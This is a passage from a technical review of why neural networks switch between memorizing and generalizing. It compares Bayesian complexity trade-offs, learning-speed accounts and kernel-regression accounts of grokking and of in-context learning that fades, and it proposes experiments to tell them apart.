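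Weight norm, the measure Varma and colleagues used, can be a poor guide to compressed size. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* explains this with a single weight that ranges from 0 to some maximum and is stored to a fixed precision. If the maximum is 8 and the precision is 0.001, the weight can hold about 13 bits. Weight decay that halves the maximum removes only one bit, while rounding to the nearest 0.01 removes more than three. A network with small weights can therefore still store a lot of detail in the later digits of those weights.

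These differences matter most when researchers choose a measure after seeing the result. Marty and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests, because they calculated the dataset size at which each switch should happen and compared it with the size they observed. Their test also relies most on learning speed to define complexity. The learning coefficient and compressed size don't define complexity by learning speed, but so far researchers have used them to check which solution is more complex, not to calculate when a network will switch from one to the other.

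## Studies of training dynamics: learning speed as a rival explanation

The crossover formulas are in terms of independent examples, but a network learns in gradient steps, each based on a batch of examples. When every batch is new, a run of 300,000 steps with 64 sequences per step uses 19.2 million examples, and doubling the steps doubles the examples. Researchers can therefore compare a theory about data with the time at which in-context learning fades, although Wurgaft and colleagues needed a fitted exponent to convert steps into evidence.

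In grokking, the dataset is fixed, so the posterior is too. If the posterior favoured the rule, it did so from the first pass through the data, and something about training kept Power and colleagues' network from learning the rule for about 100,000 steps.

### What delays the rule on a fixed dataset

Cullen and colleagues separate the question of which solution the posterior favours from the question of when training moves from one solution to another. Their formulas cover only the first. The two questions are still related, because gradient descent on small random batches is noisy and its path can often resemble random sampling from a posterior. But a sampler can take a very long time to reach the region where it will eventually spend most of its time.

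Weight decay is an example of a constant preference that can act slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a weight that isn't needed to fit any training example shrinks by 0.1% at each step. It takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1% of its starting value, and halving the weight decay doubles that time. The calculation does not involve the number of training examples. The delay that Notsawo and colleagues derived is likewise inversely proportional to the learning rate and the penalty.

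A network may also have to form new internal features before it can use the rule. Cullen and colleagues cite several theories in which training starts in a "lazy" regime, where the output weights learn quickly and the hidden layer barely moves from its random starting state. The network first memorizes using the hidden layer's random features, while the signal that reaches that layer is mostly noise from fitting individual answers. The signal later gains a component that reflects the task, and the hidden layer then learns the features that the rule needs. In these theories, even a short rule comes late because its features form slowly.

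A trade-off that depends on n cannot explain a delay during which n stays the same. Even for fading, where n grows, Carroll and colleagues attribute the resemblance between training and Bayesian inference to an "as-yet-unknown principle". They also list a real difference between training and Bayesian inference as one possible reason why networks with large pools never stop using ridge regression.

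### Where training and the posterior disagree

Chen and colleagues studied both the training and the posterior of the tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers, so the two can be compared directly. They trained it on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes, starting near a high-loss solution with four corners. The loss fell suddenly several times, with long flat stretches between drops, and the estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop. Training on a fixed dataset thus went from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when the dataset grows.

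But training did not reach the solution the posterior favors. At 1,000 examples, the hexagon's free energy is 7.4 nats lower than the pentagon's, which gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in its favor. Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, but they did see it move from the pentagon to a variant with a loss of 0.0618 and a coefficient of 8.5. This variant is as complex as the hexagon and less accurate. Judging by the two main terms, its free energy is about 3 nats higher than the pentagon's at this dataset size.

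Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transition need not be related. Two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, so that gradient descent rarely crosses from one to the other. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: if training moves from one solution to another, the posterior should make the same change at some dataset size. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. But the runs were not a severe test, because they started from a simple solution with high loss, where a fall in loss was likely to bring a rise in complexity. The hypothesis also does not predict when transitions will occur.

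### A race between copying and storing

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) make the most detailed case for learning speed in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They trained a one-layer transformer on K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a fixed random label, +1 or −1. Each input showed 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could supply the missing label by finding the matching item and copying its label, or by storing all K labels. Networks trained on far fewer than 10,000 items stored the labels and never learned to copy, while those trained on far more learned to copy.

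Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a model in which attention does the copying, a separate part of the network stores labels, and the network adds the two outputs. Two numbers describe the copying. One is β, which measures how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and the other is w, the influence of the copied label on the answer. Early in training they change at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right)$$

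Here N is the number of labelled items in the input, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. The quantity c is the average probability that the network would assign to the wrong answer using the stored labels alone. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the network memorizes. Both rates are proportional to c, so memorizing slows the learning of copying by removing the errors that drive it. If the network finishes memorizing first, it never learns to copy.

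The time needed to learn copying is proportional to N, because attention starts out spread over all N items. In separate measurements, the time needed to memorize K labels grew as $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold of

$$K^*\propto N^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}$$

so doubling the number of items in the input should make the threshold about 2.7 times as high. The exponent that Nguyen and Reddy measured in the transformer was 1.41. A lack of capacity does not explain the threshold, since the part that stores labels could memorize 50,000 items, five times as many as the threshold.

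Two features of these results are hard to explain with a posterior. The threshold changes with input length, although the copying rule stays essentially the same. The outcome also depends on the starting weights. In about 250 runs near the threshold, networks either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn it at all, with few cases in between. The model predicts this because the time to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value of β. A learner that followed the posterior would reach the same result whatever its starting weights.

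However, the exponent of 0.7 was measured rather than derived from the theory. Storing more labels presumably takes longer because there is more to store, so complexity may still influence which solution wins by affecting learning speed.

Gibson and colleagues tested directly whether learning speed affects the lower of their two thresholds, about 94 Markov chains. They scaled down the gradients for one part of the generalizing circuit, the attention to the previous symbol, without changing what the network computes from its weights. The threshold roughly doubled. Because this intervention slows learning of the general strategy without making the strategy more complex, the shift must come from speed. In a second test, they gave the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. That result is less clear because the network then has less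 to learn, which makes memorizing simpler as well as faster.

### Why the faster strategy fades

A difference in speed explains which strategy comes first, but not why a network that copies labels well would later stop. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer did so only when they penalized the weights in its attention layer more heavily than the weights that store labels. In their model, once the network has learned to copy, w stays close to the solution of

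$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{E}{\lambda}$$

where λ is now the strength of the penalty on w, and E is roughly the loss that the stored labels would leave on their own. With λ at 0.001, w is 5.2 when E is 1. It drops to 1.7 when E is 0.01, and to 0.09 when E is 0.0001. The change takes a long time because a network that copies well makes few errors for memorizing to correct. At a w of 5.2, memorizing is about 190 times slower than it would be without copying. If λ is zero, w keeps growing and copying never fades.

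A penalty that affects one strategy and barely affects the other acts as a complexity penalty, and in this case it penalizes copying more. Singh and colleagues inferred the opposite from their experiments, where a penalty on all the weights preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that in larger networks a single penalty affects the two mechanisms in ways that are hard to separate.

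Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the fading of in-context learning without a complexity penalty. They analyze a learner that has two predictors and uses whichever has the lower expected error for each input. One predictor copies labels from the context, which works immediately for any class, but its loss never reaches zero because attention always picks up some irrelevant labels. The other predictor stores the labels of each class and improves every time that class appears.

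Suppose there are ten possible labels and each class always has the same label. One of the estimators they discuss adds 1/2 to the count of every label, so after N sightings of a class it gives the right label a probability of (N + 1/2)/(N + 5). Its loss is 1.39 nats after one sighting, 0.36 after ten and 0.04 after 100. If four of the eight labels in the context are irrelevant, their bound implies a loss of at least about 0.13 nats for copying, given the limit on attention used in one of their charts. Storing has a lower loss than copying after about 33 sightings of a class. With 1,600 equally common classes, that takes about 53,000 examples.

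This account is closer to the complexity trade-off than it looks. The estimator's loss after N sightings is about 4.5/N, so the running total grows as 4.5 ln N. This is the BIC penalty for nine parameters, the number of free parameters in ten probabilities that add up to 1. Storing is inaccurate at first because the data have not yet determined its parameters, which is also why BIC penalizes it. However, doubling the number of classes only doubles the wait, since the loss from copying stays the same, whereas doubling the pool in the coin example made the crossover four times as late.

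Chan and colleagues report a related effect in Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model. Fine-tuning it to memorize certain data could weaken its in-context learning. Their theory does not predict what happens when both strategies can reach the same loss, and in some of their experiments where this was the case, in-context learning persisted.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes strategies that help each other as well as compete. In its mathematical model, in-context learning develops faster, but training eventually favours a strategy based on stored information. When the researchers made the examples in the context match the item in the question, training no longer favoured that strategy, and in-context learning persisted. A closer match presumably removes the loss gap by making copying more accurate.

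According to all these studies, the general strategy fades only if it has a lasting disadvantage, which can be a higher loss or a heavier penalty. Learning speed then affects how long the strategy lasts. Because the strategies cooperate, slowing one could also slow the other, which makes the effect of speed harder to isolate.

### The general solution as a rough version of the memorizing one

Turnbull and Simon explain fading without two separate mechanisms. They study kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new context by comparing it with the training contexts using a fixed measure of similarity. This is equivalent to learning only the weights in a sum of fixed functions. The learner has no attention and cannot form new features or circuits, yet on the regression task it first generalizes and later memorizes.

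The pool of two tasks with coefficients +1 and −1 shows how this can happen. Let S be the sum of the products xy over the pairs in the context. The memorizing strategy's estimate is then

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}}=\tanh\left(\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A learner that can use only a straight line cannot reproduce the flat ends of this curve. If each context has ten pairs with inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, the straight line with the lowest training error is about 0.082S. For the earlier context of ten noiseless pairs from a new task with a coefficient of 0.2, the line gives an estimate of 0.16, close to ridge regression's 0.195 and far from the memorizing strategy's 1.000. The straight line generalizes because it is a poor copy of the memorizing strategy. Adding terms in S³ and higher powers bends the line towards the two stored tasks.

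Turnbull and Simon show that something similar happens with larger pools. The kernel learns the memorizing solution in pieces, as polynomials of increasing degree in the numbers in the context. It first learns the degree-one part, which predicts with the average task in the pool, and then the degree-three part, which estimates the coefficients from the context much as ridge regression does. Higher-degree parts then pull the estimate towards the nearest stored tasks.

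Each part depends on different statistics of the pool, known as cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and the covariance, the third measures asymmetry, and the fourth (kurtosis) reflects how heavy the tails are. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a Gaussian, so ridge regression, the best solution for Gaussian tasks, uses none of them. A finite pool has nonzero higher cumulants by chance, but they shrink as the pool grows, which would explain why larger pools favour generalization.

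The learning order follows from the kernel's eigenvalues, positive numbers that measure how strongly the kernel favours each function. With n training contexts, the kernel learns a share $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\zeta)$ of a function with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, where ζ is the solution of

$$\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\zeta}+\frac{\delta}{\zeta}=n$$

and δ is the strength of a penalty. The shares cannot add up to more than n, so the kernel also uses up examples on functions that don't help. Before it reaches the useful degree-three part, it has to learn about L²d²/2 functions of degree two, where L is the number of pairs in the context and d is the number of coefficients. With 16 pairs and eight coefficients, that is about 8,200 functions.

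The approximation to ridge regression is often rough. With L pairs and d coefficients, the degree-three part recovers on average only L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, which is 64% when L = 16 and d = 8. One degree-five term can add another 21%. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that learn features often pick up this term early.

### Experiments that change the shape of the pool

Exact kernel regression needs too many examples to reach the memorizing stage, so Turnbull and Simon also trained a network with fixed random features and a learned output layer. With eight tasks, its error on new tasks fell after 100,000 to a million examples and rose again after about ten million. They had designed the similarity measure behind this network for the task by removing many irrelevant functions.

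Another experiment used only four tasks with three coefficients each, so storing them all takes 12 numbers. The tasks were adjusted to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly and had not memorized the tasks after nearly a billion examples.

For a test with a network that can learn features, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks for 300,000 steps without weight decay. The pools had exactly the same mean and covariance. One was otherwise random. The other two each consisted of 128 tasks and their negatives, which removes all asymmetry. They adjusted one of these to have 30% of its original kurtosis and the other to have almost none. All three transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on the random pool began to memorize first, and the one trained on the pool with 30% of its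 kurtosis began later. The one trained on the pool with almost no kurtosis was still generalizing at the end, after about 75,000 sequences per task.

This result is hard to explain for any theory that measures complexity by the number of stored tasks. The symmetric pools should be easier to store, because 128 tasks determine the other 128. The loss gap probably changed little, because ridge regression's expected loss depends only on the pool's mean and covariance, which are the same for all three pools, and the memorizing strategy can usually identify one of 256 tasks from a few pairs, whatever the pool's kurtosis. Given less to store and a similar loss gap, the crossover formula would predict earlier memorizing in the symmetric pools, but the transformers memorized those pools later.

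### Whether the kernel account is a true rival

Turnbull and Simon derive fading without fitting any curves to training runs, and they describe a general solution as underfitting, not as a separate strategy. But they also call it "just a simpler version of the memorizing solution", and their learner does have a complexity penalty. Kernel ridge regression, the penalized form that they analyze, chooses the function f that minimizes

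$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(z_i)\big)^2+\delta\sum_k\frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $z_i$ is a training context, $y_i$ is its target, and $a_k$ is the amount of function k in f. Dividing by 2δ gives the negative log posterior, apart from a constant, of a Bayesian learner that expects noise with variance δ and gives each $a_k$ a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\lambda_k$. The posterior is also Gaussian, so its peak and its mean coincide. Kernel ridge regression therefore makes the same predictions as the average of a Bayesian posterior over functions, known as a Gaussian process.

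The first sum grows with the number of examples, while the penalty applies only once, as in the trade-off with fixed complexity costs. The exchange argument also carries over. If we replace the training error by n times the expected error, the total penalty of the best f never falls as n grows. What changes is that the learner doesn't choose between two complete strategies. It pays for each function separately and gradually, and functions with small eigenvalues are expensive. If the functions don't interfere with one another, the learned share of function k is

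$$\frac{n\lambda_k}{n\lambda_k+\delta}$$

Eigenvalues also determine learning speed. When gradient descent trains such a learner without a penalty, the share it has learned by time $t$ of the function with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is $1-e^{-\lambda_k t}$. With $\delta = 1$, two functions might compare as follows.

| | Eigenvalue | Examples needed to learn half | Training time needed to learn half |
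|---|---|---|---|
| Function used to generalize | 0.01 | 100 | 69 |
| Function used to memorize | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,931 |

The second function takes 100 times as long on both measures. In a kernel trained by ordinary gradient descent, "simple" and "quickly learned" are the same property, so we cannot tell from its learning order whether simplicity or learning speed matters. The kernel account is therefore a rival to the idea of two separate strategies and to storage as a measure of complexity, but not to complexity penalties in general.

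It is less certain that this account describes transformers. Very wide networks can behave like kernels under suitable settings, but ordinary transformers learn features, and the evidence that they learn in the same order comes mainly from the kurtosis experiment. Kernels also only add detail as data grow, so the account explains why a network would move away from ridge regression, but not why a network in a grokking run would replace stored answers with a rule.

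### Separating slow learning from high complexity

Training a transformer on Turnbull and Simon's four carefully arranged tasks would help identify the right measure of complexity. If storage matters most, the transformer should memorize the tasks almost immediately, as Carroll and colleagues' transformers did with very small random pools. If it follows the kernel's order, it should generalize for a long time before memorizing them.

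To separate the effects of complexity and speed, researchers must change one without the other. Gibson and colleagues' method of scaling gradients does this at the threshold where networks start to generalize, and researchers could also apply it to the later change, when in-context learning fades. They would slow only the memorizing circuit and record when the fading occurs. Scaling the gradients does not change the loss or complexity of either solution, so fading should occur at the same number of examples if the posterior determines the crossover, and later if speed controls the timing.

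Another test would be to start one network from the memorizing solution and another from ridge regression, then train both on the same fixed set of sequences. If a complexity penalty fully determines the outcome, both should reach the same solution. In grokking, Varma and colleagues' ungrokking runs, which made an equivalent comparison, had mixed results because the starting point still affected the final training loss.

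Raventós and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of sequences per step, but both changes also altered the number of examples. The most direct test would train one network on new sequences throughout and another on the same 100,000 sequences, repeated for the same number of steps. If the fading of in-context learning depends on the number of distinct examples, the second network should keep the strategy that 100,000 examples favour. If it depends on the number of steps, in-context learning should fade at about the same time in both networks. Researchers would also have to check that the second network had not memorized its sequences, which would introduce a third strategy.
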